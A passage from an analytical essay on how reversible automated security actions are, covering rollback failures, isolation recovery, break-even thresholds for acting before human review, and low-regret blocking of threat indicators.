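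The third requirement fails whenever the error has already reached somebody else. *Parallax* (2026), a design for AI agents that can roll back their own actions, has the same limit. It covers changes on the local system, but not emails already sent or requests already made to outside services. Taken literally, the requirement would make almost every wrongful block irreversible, since the blocked person has usually noticed. Waghmare and Sufi soften the requirement by ignoring incidental notifications and applying the strictest treatment only to actions meant to deliver content to outsiders. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

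### Five classes, from no effect to irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how freely an agent may take each kind.

| Class | What it covers | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
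| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also any change to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or make good | Never act alone |

An action takes the class of its worst effect, and an unclassified action counts as R4. An operator can move some actions down to R1 by saving a copy of the earlier state, but the software must confirm that the copy exists before it acts.

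An R1 action can be undone by restoring exactly what was lost, and an R2 action by compensating with something close enough. For example, if a mail filter destroys an invoice and the supplier sends another, the customer has the same invoice a day late. An action counts as R2 only if the *principal*, the party whose authority the agent uses, accepts the difference. In network defence, the principal is the organisation that runs the security system, but the person it locks out may be a customer or a patient, who has no say in whether a restored login is close enough.

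Nearly all containment falls into R3, because suspending an account changes access and isolating a machine changes availability. The suggested rule would require a person to approve every case, which would rule out automatic containment.

Network defence researchers are more permissive. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposed set of rules for automated defenders, counts quarantining a machine as reversible if the system can roll it back within a set time, such as a few minutes. It puts revoking credentials in a higher-risk tier. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a defender that may isolate an email or cut off a live session on its own, because its designers consider these actions reversible, but needs a person's authorisation to wipe data or destroy a credential.

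The two schemes differ mostly in what has to be restored. Kang and colleagues measure how long the machine takes to return to a safe state, which may well be only minutes. Waghmare and Sufi put every change to availability, however brief, in R3, and acknowledge that the class mixes such changes with recoveries that need a person. A spare laptop that loses its connection for five minutes therefore gets the same class as a hospital server that is down all night. A security team needs to distinguish those two cases, and cannot do so from either scheme's label for the type of action alone.

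The label "reversible" can mislead even for an action as simple as closing a browser tab. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tabs without saving, and reopened them with the browser's restore function. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

### When undoing destroys later work

An action can become harder to reverse over time because people keep working. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files. An agent edited a file, and in some runs another writer then changed it too. The researchers tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

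Restoring a saved copy of the whole file fully undid the agent's edit when nobody else had changed the file since. When somebody had, it erased that person's work in all eight runs. A more cautious method restored the copy only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit, so it lost no one's work but left the agent's edit in place whenever someone else had changed the file. A third method merged the versions. It removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's if the two were in different paragraphs, but if they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

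Such a loss can escape notice. In one test, an agent created a table in SQLite, a common database program, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the new row. A check that compared the database only with its earlier state would have reported a perfect recovery. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, a standard undo command removed a colleague's later change from the history and left the agent's change there.

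The same thing could happen with user accounts. Suppose a defender saves a user's permissions, suspends the account, and restores the saved permissions a week later. If a manager revoked one of those permissions during the week, the user gets it back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, warns that rollback can re-grant revoked permissions this way. It found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered had any rollback mechanism.

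Waghmare and Sufi's tests show that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers picked cases that were likely to expose problems, and the eight runs in which a saved copy erased someone's work used four variants of the same kind of text. They didn't test simultaneous changes. They also didn't test changes to permissions or access, which make up most containment.

The class labels have weaker support than the tests. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 software tools with AI assistance. Sufi alone reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Even so, only 75 of the 148 completed ratings matched the draft. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, Sufi kept one in that class and moved the other 30 to a higher class. Some of those moves may also be mistaken, but a label that is too low does the most damage in R1, where an agent may change things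 without asking.

### Someone has to notice

Someone has to notice an error before it can be undone. When Defender isolates a Windows computer, the user sees a message on the screen, but Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* states that the message isn't available on other platforms. Security staff can see more, because suspended users and contained devices are labeled in the incident record, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. The label shows what the system did, but not whether it was a mistake. A visitor whom a website wrongly blocks sees only an error page, and someone waiting for an email that a filter has quarantined may see nothing.

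*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a system that repairs large computer networks and saves a device's configuration before changing it. If a check after the change fails, or the service deteriorates too far, the system restores the old configuration without waiting for a person. A security product could use the same method to catch a wrongful action that brings down a busy server. It would be much less likely to catch one wrongly suspended account, because the service as a whole would still look healthy.

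For that account, the organisation depends on the user complaining. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Monitoring was clearly visible in 37, recovery from errors in two, and a way for affected people to challenge an action in one. The sample was not representative, and products may have controls that their makers don't describe, so the counts mainly show what designers choose to write about. But the gap is a real problem for a locked-out customer, who may have no notice, no reference number and nowhere to ask for a correction even when the operator holds a complete technical record.

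A learned defender can also lack a record of what it has done. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental defender that combines fixed rules with a language model. The model receives a history of recent actions, limited to 30 entries by default. If it blocked an account, that entry would eventually drop out of the history, and nothing there would show that the account was still locked. The researchers therefore gave the model a separate list of every block and isolation still in force.

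### The way back has to stay open

An isolated computer can receive the order to reconnect only if isolation leaves some connection open. Defender keeps a link to Microsoft's security service open for this purpose. According to Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, the computer has to contact the service, so isolation ends only after its next check-in. That normally takes a few minutes.

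The link can fail if the computer sends all its traffic through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel to the company's network. Isolation closes the tunnel, so the computer can no longer reach the service that would release it. Red Canary, a security company, advises asking the user to disconnect the VPN. Microsoft warns that computers behind a web proxy might not recover from isolation either. For a Windows computer that stops responding, Microsoft offers a release script that works only on that computer and expires after three days. Someone has to get the script onto the computer without using the network.

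Other products have the same weakness. In NetWitness' *What to do when host cannot rejoin network after it is isolated*, the only remedy for an isolated computer on a VPN is to remove the security software by hand, add the VPN to the list of permitted addresses and reinstall the software. An employee working from home may need a technician's help, and a company with hundreds of such machines would have to repair each one by hand, as companies did after CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024.

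Isolating a computer can also block its repair. In *Remove a wiped device from Defender For Endpoint isolation*, a Microsoft customer (The_Red_Telletubby, 2024) described isolating a computer that had run malware and then trying to reinstall its system from a server on the company network. The isolated computer couldn't reach the server. The release script failed, and the computer still seemed to be isolated after staff had wiped it. This is one forum post, and the cause is unclear, but the conflict between isolation and network repair is easy to foresee. Microsoft now offers a selective mode that keeps chosen repair and monitoring tools connected, whereas full isolation allows no exceptions. Each exception makes recovery easier but also gives an intruder another possible route.

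A company can find many of these problems in advance by rehearsing its rollbacks. Kang and colleagues would require a rehearsed rollback for every reversible action, and would time the recovery from the start of the rollback until the system is back in a safe state. If the rehearsal failed or took too long, the defender would lose its authority to take that action until it passed a new test. They illustrate their rules with invented incidents rather than trials in a working security team. The requirement is easy to adopt for laptops, but would be harder to meet for a hospital's main server, because the rehearsal could interrupt the service.

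### Reversible is not the same as harmless

Reversibility is one of four factors that determine the overall harm from a wrongful action. The others are its scope, the probability that the verdict is wrong, and its *severity*, meaning how badly it damages whatever it affects. Disconnecting a factory controller for 30 seconds may be easy to undo and still ruin a batch of medicine, while deleting a spare copy of an old log is irreversible but may hurt nobody. Reversible actions are therefore different from *low-regret actions*, which are very unlikely to disrupt operations whether or not the verdict is right.

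One of Kang and colleagues' invented incidents shows how a successful rollback can hide severe harm. A defender detects files being renamed in bulk on an important server, mistakes this approved migration for ransomware and isolates the server, which interrupts a service that customers use. The sample audit fails the isolation because the defender had not been given information about the migration, but it passes the rollback. A manager who looked only at the rollback result would miss the interruption to customers.

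Combining these quantities in one score can also hide something important. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes a formula for deciding when software may repair a failing online service by itself:

confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

Here *B* is the action's scope, *B*max is the largest scope among the actions considered in that incident, and *r* measures how easily people can undo that type of action, from 0 to 1. The researchers set *r* from 30 hand-labelled recoveries. Returning to an earlier configuration scored 0.90 and restarting scored 0.10. By default, the software acts alone if the result is 0.6 or more.

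A restart with the largest scope scores 0.10 and goes to a person, while one with a fifth of that scope scores 0.82 and goes ahead, although it is no easier to undo. Under the same formula, wiping a disk would score 0.90 if *r* were 0 and its scope were a tenth of the largest. Small scope is a good reason to worry less about many errors, but the data on that disk would still be lost. A security team using such a score would need a separate rule for permanent destruction.

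An error that affects more computers can also take longer to undo. Microsoft says the interface that scripts use to release isolated computers accepts at most 1,500 requests an hour. Releasing 10,000 wrongly isolated computers this way would take more than six hours, even if every request worked the first time.

Human approval may make an error less likely, but it does not make the action easier to undo. For example, if a manager approves wiping a disk, the files are no easier to recover. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on what the tool does and what a rollback requires in practice.

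### What remains after common security actions

The times in the following table start when someone with the necessary authority decides to undo the action. Vendors publish few such times, so most are rough estimates.

| Action | How people undo it | Time to undo | Likely residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped packet | They can't; the sender's software may send it again | Seconds, if the second copy gets through | A failed page or payment if it doesn't |
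| Blocked address | Remove it from the block list | Minutes | Lost visits and orders from everyone who shares the address |
| Quarantined email | Release it to the inbox | Minutes | A late reply or an expired link |
| Quarantined file | Restore it from quarantine | Minutes, or longer if the computer is off | Work that failed while the file was missing |
| Deleted file | Copy it from a backup | Minutes to days; impossible without a backup | Changes made since the backup |
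| Suspended account | Re-enable it | Minutes | Missed work and any unsaved changes |
| Reset password | Set a new one and update every place that stored the old one | Minutes for one person; possibly days for a shared account | Services that fail until someone updates them |
| Isolated laptop | Release it remotely, or run a script on it | Minutes, or days if someone has to reach it | Missed deadlines and meetings |
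| Isolated hospital or factory server | Reconnect it, restart the systems that depend on it and catch up on missing records | Minutes for the connection; hours or days for the service | Delayed treatment or spoiled goods |
| Wiped disk | Reinstall the system and restore a backup | Hours to days | Data newer than the backup, and evidence of what happened |

When a system judges a file malicious, it can quarantine or delete it, and either action stops a malicious program from running. Quarantine keeps a copy, which is the first thing needed to restore the file, but the copy takes up some storage. Quarantining files instead of deleting them is one of the few ways to make errors much easier to reverse without slowing the response.

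Resetting a password is harder to undo than suspending an account. Suspension leaves the password in place, so re-enabling the account lets everything that uses it log in again, but a reset breaks every program that has stored the old password. The worst case is the main administrator account of a Windows network. Boboila and colleagues explain that its password may be stored in service settings, scheduled tasks and saved sessions across the network, and that nobody can reliably list them all before the reset takes effect. Staff also use this account to recover the network. The researchers conclude that no autonomous system can safely reset its password, so their defender blocks the account's network logins and advises a person to change the password.

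Errors that affect servers other people depend on can do the most serious lasting harm. Suppose a hospital's security system wrongly isolates the server that holds scans, and a doctor has to postpone an urgent treatment. An administrator can reconnect the server within minutes of learning of the error, with every scan intact, but that won't undo any decline in the patient's condition during the wait. A factory has a similar problem if a batch has to leave the oven at a set time. The length of the interruption is a poor guide to the harm in such cases, because a ten-minute outage may be harmless at noon but very harmful when somebody needs a scan.

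Timing matters for ordinary computers too. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), automatic containment isolated an engineer during an incident, when colleagues may have needed the engineer most.

Isolating a server can also affect more machines than it appears to. One physical server often runs several *virtual machines*, which behave like separate computers. Microsoft says that if an administrator isolates a server that runs them with its Hyper-V software, they all lose their network connection. For servers that a whole network depends on, such as those that hold its list of accounts, Defender can block particular ports and directions of traffic instead of cutting off the server completely. This keeps the server working, which reduces the lasting harm from an error more than releasing the server faster would.

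### Releasing a real intruder

Releasing an account or a machine can also be a mistake, if the original verdict was right. Boboila and colleagues write that an automated defender faces a dilemma, because lifting a block too early lets the attacker return with a stolen password, but keeping it in place increasingly burdens the organisation. The defender can't just wait for the alerts to stop, because a stolen password works long after every other trace of the theft has disappeared. On Windows networks, an attacker can often log in with the password's *hash*, a scrambled version stored by the system that stays valid until somebody changes the password.

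In one experiment, the researchers gave an automated attacker a stolen administrator password on a network built for security exercises. A defender that followed fixed rules ended the attacker's session on a central server each time it detected one. This happened three times, and the attacker returned within minutes each time. The experiment didn't lift an isolation early, so it is only indirect evidence about the risk of doing so. But a released machine or account would face the same attacker with the same valid password.

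Under Trend Micro's instructions, staff restore an isolated endpoint's connection after they have resolved the security problem. Other products, like Defender, end isolation after a set time. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* gives automatic isolations a default length of one day.

A time limit on isolation helps the owner of a wrongly isolated laptop, but it helps an intruder just as much if nobody has removed the malware or changed the stolen password by then. Ending isolation too early is also harder to correct than ending it too late. If an unnecessary isolation lasts a day too long, an administrator can still end it, though the owner will have missed some work. If the isolation ends too early and the intruder copies the customer database, isolating the machine again won't get the data back.

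Someone has to work out whether the original verdict was right before deciding whether to release the account or machine or keep it isolated. The automatic action skipped this investigation, which may take just as long afterwards. Being able to undo an action therefore only postpones human review. In the meantime, the delay harms the person who can't use their account or machine, whereas a delay before acting would have left the organisation exposed to a possible attack.

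## When acting at once costs less than waiting

To decide whether its software should act before a person reviews an alarm, a security team can estimate how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm a wrongful action and a delay would each cause.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged event is an attack. Let *G* be the damage the attack would do while a person reviews the case, and let *H* be the cost of a wrongful action:

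*H* = hourly disruption × hours until staff undo the action + residue

If the system acts first, it makes a mistake only when the event is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*H*. If it waits, the expected cost is *pG*. Acting first is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*H* < *pG*

Adding *pH* to both sides and dividing by *H* + *G* gives the break-even rule:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *G*)

The rule assumes that acting at once prevents all of *G* and that the reviewer judges correctly. If the action would stop only half the damage, the team should use half of *G*.

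Suppose a review takes an hour and an attack would do $300,000 of damage in that time. The costs in this table are invented.

| Action | Disruption | Residue | *H* | Acting first is cheaper if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $40 an hour for 2 hours | $20 | $100 | About 0.03% |
| Isolate a payment server | $100,000 an hour for 2 hours | $50,000 | $250,000 | About 45% |
| Wipe the payment server | $100,000 an hour for 10 hours | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | About 87% |

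Isolating the laptop is worthwhile even if only one such alarm in 3,000 is real, while the wipe is worthwhile only if the alarm is almost certainly real. The table uses the same *G* throughout to make the rows comparable, although an intruder on a payment server would probably do more damage than one on a laptop. It also ignores the extra hour that a server under attack spends offline if the system isolates it before the review rather than after. Subtracting the $100,000 cost of that hour from *G* raises the threshold for isolating the payment server from 45% to 56%.

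Faster review also raises the thresholds. If damage accumulates at a steady rate and an analyst can decide within ten minutes, *G* falls to $50,000 and the payment server's threshold rises from 45% to 83%. A company that hires analysts for a night shift therefore has reason to let its software take fewer actions without review.

The rule comes from research on classifiers whose mistakes have unequal costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version that also includes the costs of correct decisions. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

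Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different starting points. A widely used cost table for German loans assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good borrower and 0 to refusing a bad one. The bank lends nothing in either case, so its cash flow is the same and the two entries should be equal.

A security team can make a similar mistake by counting damage that a review would not cause. *Cost Factors and Metrics* defines "damage cost" as the damage an attack does when detection is absent or ineffective. *G* is only the part of that damage that happens during the review.

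*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) uses figures for an attack on the casino company MGM Resorts to calculate the threshold for *p* above which containment costs less than waiting. It puts the cost of containment at $15 million, the expected loss at $92.58 million and the probability of a successful exploit at 0.739. Dividing 15 by 0.739 × 92.58 gives a threshold of about 22%, which the model's estimate of *p* passed after 58 seconds.

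The break-even rule, which counts the cost of containment only when containment is a mistake, gives a threshold of 18% on the same figures. But both results compare the cost of containment with the whole expected loss. If waiting for a review would allow only a tenth of that loss, *G* would be about $6.8 million and the break-even threshold would rise to 69%.

### When nearly every alarm is false

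A network might have a million events a day, ten of them attacks. If its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events, it will flag about 10 attacks and 1,000 harmless events a day, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied this arithmetic to network security in 2000. Its example is a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real if it wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, but only about 2% if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000. Detecting more intrusions makes much less difference. At the lower false-alarm rate, raising detection from 70% to 100% increases the share of real alarms only from 58% to 66%.

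Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the main limit on intrusion detection, because operators stop trusting a device that is usually wrong. The evidence came from places such as power stations and paper mills, since nobody had tested this on security staff.

Unlike an analyst, however, software keeps responding no matter how many alarms are false, and an alarm that is real 1% of the time is about 30 times as reliable as the laptop rule requires. If all 1,010 alarms concern laptops, isolating them costs about $100,000 a day in wrongful disruption, while leaving them connected during review costs about $3 million a day in attack damage. A detector that raises too many false alarms to hold an analyst's attention can therefore be good enough to trigger a cheap action. If the same alarms concerned payment servers, acting on all of them would cost about $250 million to prevent the same $3 million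 of damage.

Most automatic responders are probably far more accurate than this example. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reports a simulation in which only 2 of 16 actions a day were wrongful. But even a modest number of errors can do more harm than an attack if each one is serious.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on a network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker had two hours to break in while simulated employees worked and set off false alerts. A defender could power off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The defender received a penalty for each machine the attacker controlled and each machine the defender disabled, and the penalty grew for as long as either condition lasted. The table shows the average total penalties.

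| Defender | Attacker on a direct route to one target | Attacker who explores widely |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Best trained agent | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Doing nothing led to smaller losses against the direct attacker than any automated defence. On these averages, attack damage would have had to count for about 3.4 times as much for the best trained agent to be worth running. The agents had no command for turning a machine back on, so every mistake kept adding to their losses until the two hours ended. The human results come from only five people. The network's designers also gave availability a high weight, and a company that cared more about secrecy would rank the same behaviour differently.

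### When staff cannot undo errors quickly enough

The laptop rule depends on staff releasing each machine within two hours. Suppose they can check and release only 200 laptops a day, while the system isolates 1,010. By the end of the first day, 810 laptops are waiting. The next table assumes that staff work eight-hour days and release laptops in the order the system isolated them.

| End of day | Laptops waiting | Wait for the next laptop | *H* | Threshold for isolating it |
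|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 | 4 working days | $1,300 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1,620 | 8 working days | $2,600 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2,430 | 12 working days | $3,900 | 1.3% |

Only about 1% of the alarms are real, so by the end of the third day the rule no longer supports isolating another laptop, even though neither the detector nor the attackers have changed. Each error is still technically reversible, since one command reconnects the laptop, but an employee who has to wait two and a half weeks for that is unlikely to see the error as reversible.

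These figures are still too low. They keep the residue at $20, although a person without a computer for 12 days will miss more than one deadline. They also leave out the delay to everyone further back in the queue. Each extra isolation delays every later laptop by 1/200 of a working day, which costs about $1.60 per laptop, or about $1,600 for each day's new arrivals. A system that considers one laptop at a time will therefore keep isolating laptops after it should have stopped.

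Staff could clear the queue by releasing every laptop unchecked, but about ten of the laptops isolated each day really are under attack. They could also cap automatic isolations at 200 a day and choose the laptops with the highest scores. This would keep the queue short, but if false alarms used up the cap by noon, an attack at two o'clock would have to wait for a reviewer.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) calculates a similar ceiling for AI projects in general. In its example, staff can review 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the errors in the cases they review. The expected loss stays within the organisation's limit up to 921 cases a day. At 1,644 cases a day, staff would have to review 1,451 to keep the loss within that limit. A pilot on a few hundred cases a day could look safe without revealing this problem, because at that volume the expected loss is within the limit even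 without review.

### The asymmetry argument

Many people who favour automatic action argue that a system should block when the evidence is unclear, without doing the break-even calculation, because an administrator can lift a wrong block but nobody can recall stolen data. In the break-even rule, *H* is limited because staff can end the disruption once they find the mistake, while *G* may have no limit.

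Acting at once makes sense when a wrong block is easy to correct and an attack would do permanent damage. This is a good argument for isolating laptops when few of them need releasing, but it is weaker as a general rule. A company with good backups can restore files that ransomware has encrypted, while a hospital patient can't recover the hours lost when a server is wrongly isolated. Booker and Musman observe that hurried responses are sometimes "worse than the attack itself".

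*G* can be hard to estimate for industrial networks. *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* (Mern, Hatch and colleagues, 2021) describes intruders who prepare for months and then carry out the attack within hours. Waiting for a review during those final hours could let the intruders destroy equipment or kill somebody, but the defender may not know which stage the attack has reached. The security team also has to choose a price for a death before it can use the break-even rule.

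The people harmed by a wrongful action are often different from those who benefit from fast action. Suppose an online shop suspends a customer's account by mistake. The shop loses $20 in sales, and the customer loses $400 because the account held a ticket for that evening. If a real attack would cost the shop $2,000 during a review, the shop lowers its own expected losses by suspending the account at once when the probability of an attack is above about 1%. Including the customer's loss raises that threshold to about 17%. A shop that considers only its own losses would therefore suspend an account on a 5% suspicion, although waiting would have a lower expected cost for the shop and customer combined.

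Naming the responsible parties only partly solves this. In their hypothetical case of a server isolated during an approved migration, Kang and colleagues divide responsibility among the deployer, which had not told the system about the migration; the supplier, whose detector was too sensitive to changes in its data; and the infrastructure provider, which had to deliver reliable logs. They would also require two independent signs of ransomware before the system isolates a server again. These measures are sensible, but they don't compensate the customers who lost the service, and an organisation that doesn't compensate those customers has little reason to include them in *H*.

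A model's score may also be a poor estimate of *p*. The SnortML demonstration network was trained on only two examples, so there is little reason to believe that 97% of the requests it scores at 0.97 are attacks. Elkan explains that naive Bayes, a common type of classifier, tends to give scores too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking cases in roughly the right order. Elkan recommends finding the right cut-off by testing instead of reading the score as a probability.

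A score also has to be corrected for the base rate. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events gives an event a score of 0.99. On a network where one event in 100,000 is an attack, Elkan's correction reduces that to about 0.1%. In the invented example, that is still high enough to justify isolating a laptop but far too low to justify isolating a payment server. The correction assumes that attacks and harmless events each look the same as they did in training, so it can be wrong if attackers have changed their methods.

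Very low thresholds are hard to check. A team would have to investigate many thousands of alarms of one kind to learn whether more than 0.03% are real, because at that rate only about one in 3,000 is an attack. In practice, a threshold of 0.03% means isolating the laptop after any alarm. An overall accuracy figure can't replace this check. Microsoft claims 99% precision for containment, but that is an average, and the detector could be much less reliable for one rare kind of server.

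The rule also adds up errors as if they were independent, but one faulty verdict can affect thousands of machines at once and fill the release queue within a minute.

### What waiting preserves

Environmental economists make a similar argument about irreversible harm, but usually to support waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs often justifies holding back.

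In *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, Dasgupta (2017) restates their model with a forest that a government could clear for mining. The government decides once now and once later, when it will know how valuable the forest is. If it could restore the forest at will, it would only need to consider whether mining is profitable today. If clearing is permanent, today's profit must also cover the expected loss from clearing a forest that turns out to be worth keeping.

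Suppose clearing a forest for a mine would earn 10 now, with a 50% chance of causing a loss of 30 later. Ignoring interest, the project would go ahead if clearing were reversible, but if clearing is permanent, the project has to earn more than 15 now. That extra 15 is the *option value* of keeping the forest. It exists even if the government doesn't mind risk, because keeping the forest lets the government use what it learns later.

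Wiping a server is like clearing the forest. Suppose an alarm about the payment server has a 90% chance of being real, just above the 87% threshold for a wipe. Wiping at once has an expected cost of $200,000, compared with $270,000 for leaving the server running during the review. If those were the only two choices, a system following the rule would wipe the server.

But the system could isolate the server, wait for the review, and wipe it only if the alarm is real. If the alarm is false, this costs $250,000. If it is real, the rebuild starts an hour late, which costs $100,000. The expected cost is 0.1 × $250,000 + 0.9 × $100,000, or $115,000, less than either of the other choices. Isolation is valuable here because it stops the intruder without destroying the data before the review. A system that can only wipe or wait will sometimes destroy data unnecessarily.

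Waiting preserves the defender's options only if the effects of waiting can be reversed. A forest is still there while a government waits to decide, but if a server is left running during a review, an intruder may copy the customer database, and no later decision can undo that.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example in which acting and waiting both have irreversible effects. A government can spend $2 billion to end a source of pollution, or wait ten years to learn how harmful the pollution is. It can't recover the money once spent, and the pollution persists for a long time. A conventional calculation puts the benefit of acting now at $0.5 billion more than the cost. Waiting is better still, by $87 million, because the government might learn that it needn't spend the money.

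Either of two changes reverses that answer. If the pollution breaks down half as fast, acting now is better than waiting by $162 million. If it breaks down at the original rate but the government can recover 90% of its spending by cancelling the policy later, acting now is better by $98 million. The break-even recovery is about 75%. These percentages apply only to Pindyck's example, but the same reasoning applies to containment. An isolation that leaves little harm after release is like a policy whose spending can mostly be recovered, so a defender can act on less evidence. If most of the harm would remain after release, being able to release is a poor reason to act early.

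Waiting also gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty, as OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains. An alarm raised at three in the morning may go unread until eight, and for those five hours the company bears the risk of waiting without learning anything from a reviewer. The case for acting first is therefore stronger at night, unless the software can collect more evidence on its own.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long a defender should wait for further signals before acting on an alarm. In its simulations, a simplified version of the best policy did better than the common practice of acting after a fixed number of alarms.

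*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) studies decoy systems that help identify employees who misuse their access. It compares acting on an employee's second visit to a decoy with waiting for a third. Waiting reduced false accusations but gave real culprits more time. Waiting had the lower expected cost in 22 of 27 comparisons, once the number of decoys and the length of monitoring had been adjusted to suit. As the damage from an attack rose relative to the cost of a false accusation, the design with the lowest expected cost allowed more false accusations.

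Option value may matter less than getting the basic costs right. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but influenced the decision considerably less than how the researchers valued the forest. A security team could well find the same. Few companies know what an hour without their payment server costs, and a tenfold error in that figure would change the threshold for acting far more than a refined theory of when to wait.

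## Rules for letting an action run without approval

To use the break-even formula, a security team has to know the probability that an alarm is real and how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm or ignoring a real one. Few teams have good figures for these, so researchers have proposed simpler rules for deciding which actions software may take without approval.

### Blocking what nobody uses

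Security teams can subscribe to feeds of *indicators of compromise*, which are internet addresses, domain names and files that somebody has linked to an attack. The feeds are so long and noisy that many teams don't use them. *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) describes a method that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) developed for acting on indicators automatically. The method separates *low-regret* blocks, which should disrupt nothing even if the indicator is harmless, from *high-regret* blocks, which might cause disruption.

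The software first discards indicators that the organisation's rules mark as false positives or that its existing tools already block. It also compares each indicator with an allow list of addresses, sites and files that the organisation relies on, and passes any match to an analyst. It then searches the organisation's records to see whether anyone there has ever contacted the address or used the file. If nobody has, the software blocks the indicator. Otherwise, it checks logs, reputation services and company policy, then either blocks the indicator or passes it to an analyst.

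Suppose a threat feed lists two addresses as malicious, and a law firm's security software checks both. Nobody at the firm has ever contacted the first, so the software blocks it without approval. If the feed was wrong, the firm loses nothing, because nobody there was trying to reach that address. The second belongs to a cloud company that also hosts the firm's documents, so an analyst has to decide whether to block it.

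Low regret therefore differs from reversibility. Wrongly isolating a laptop is reversible, but the owner still loses working time, so it matters how often such verdicts are right. Blocking an unused address does almost no harm even when the verdict is wrong, so a weak suspicion is enough to justify it. Acting on suspicion is useful because attackers often stop using an indicator before it can be confirmed as malicious, as Frick explains in a companion paper, *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage* (2021).

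In pilot work by Johns Hopkins APL, up to 99% of the indicators that weren't false positives had never been used, and so passed the test. The laboratory also ran a year-long trial with four US states, a county in Arizona and the organisation through which American state and local governments share warnings. According to APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial*, response time fell from about three days to less than three minutes. One state blocked 270,000 attacks from a single source on the day the source first appeared. *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response*, from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that funded the trial, gives similar times between first identifying an indicator and blocking it.

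Frick notes that analysts usually get to indicators when their other duties allow, so much of the three days may have been waiting time. The 270,000 attacks show how active the source was, but not how many would have succeeded. Neither APL nor CISA reports how many legitimate connections the trial blocked, the figure that would best show whether the regret was low.

In the pilots, organisations did better when analysts checked automatic blocks afterwards and fixed any problems than when they reviewed each indicator before blocking it. Frick gives no figures for the difference, but it is plausible because a wrongful block on an unused address gives an analyst little to fix.

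The method depends on good records. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the Australian government's guidance on security automation, gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers and can't see what happens on the other two. With a similar gap in its web-traffic logs, a company could block an address that one of its offices uses every day. Even with complete logs, the company can't be sure what it will need next week. It may come to rely on a new supplier's website that nobody there uses today, so Frick recommends making every block easy to undo.

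The label "low-regret" can also be applied to actions that it doesn't fit. Johns Hopkins APL's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) gives locking an account after repeated failed logins as an example, because the practice is widely accepted. But a lockout disrupts the work of an employee who has forgotten a password. In the companion paper, Frick counts an indicator as low-regret if its domain is newly registered, since few organisations depend on a new domain, or if an analyst has confirmed that the indicator is malicious. An analyst's confirmation makes a block more likely to be right, but the block can still harm a legitimate business that shares an address with a criminal's page.

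Attackers also routinely change the addresses from which they control infected machines, so blocking one of these addresses is useful only briefly, according to *Deploying Indicators of Compromise (IOCs) for Network Defense* (Watson, 2021). Watson finds indicators most valuable when attackers reuse them against several organisations and commercial security products don't yet recognise them. Once those products do, an organisation can let its own blocks lapse and rely on the products instead.

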